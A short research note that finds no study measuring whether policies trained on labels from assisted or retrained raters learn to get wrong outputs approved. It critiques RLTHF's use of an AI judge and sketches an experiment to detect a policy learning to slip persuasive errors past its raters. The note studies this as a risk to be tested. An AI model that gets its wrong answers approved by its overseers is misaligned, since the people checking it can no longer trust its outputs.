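A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trained a policy on labels from retrained or assisted raters and then measured how many of its wrong outputs people approved.

The nearest result came from *RLTHF* (2025), which combined AI labels with human corrections on selected comparisons. The resulting policies outperformed policies trained entirely on human labels, with only 6–7% of the human labelling. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the outputs, so any persuasive error that led it to prefer an output would have counted as an improvement.

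The missing experiment would train two policies from the same starting point, one on ordinary raters' labels and the other on labels from retrained or assisted raters. Both kinds of raters would then judge new outputs from both policies, without knowing which policy wrote them, and the researchers would compare the verdicts with gold labels. If the retrained or assisted raters approved more of the second policy's answers than the first's on questions that both policies got wrong, that would be evidence that the second policy had learned to get past them. The researchers would also need to count each policy's wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, to see whether the second policy still made fewer mistakes overall.
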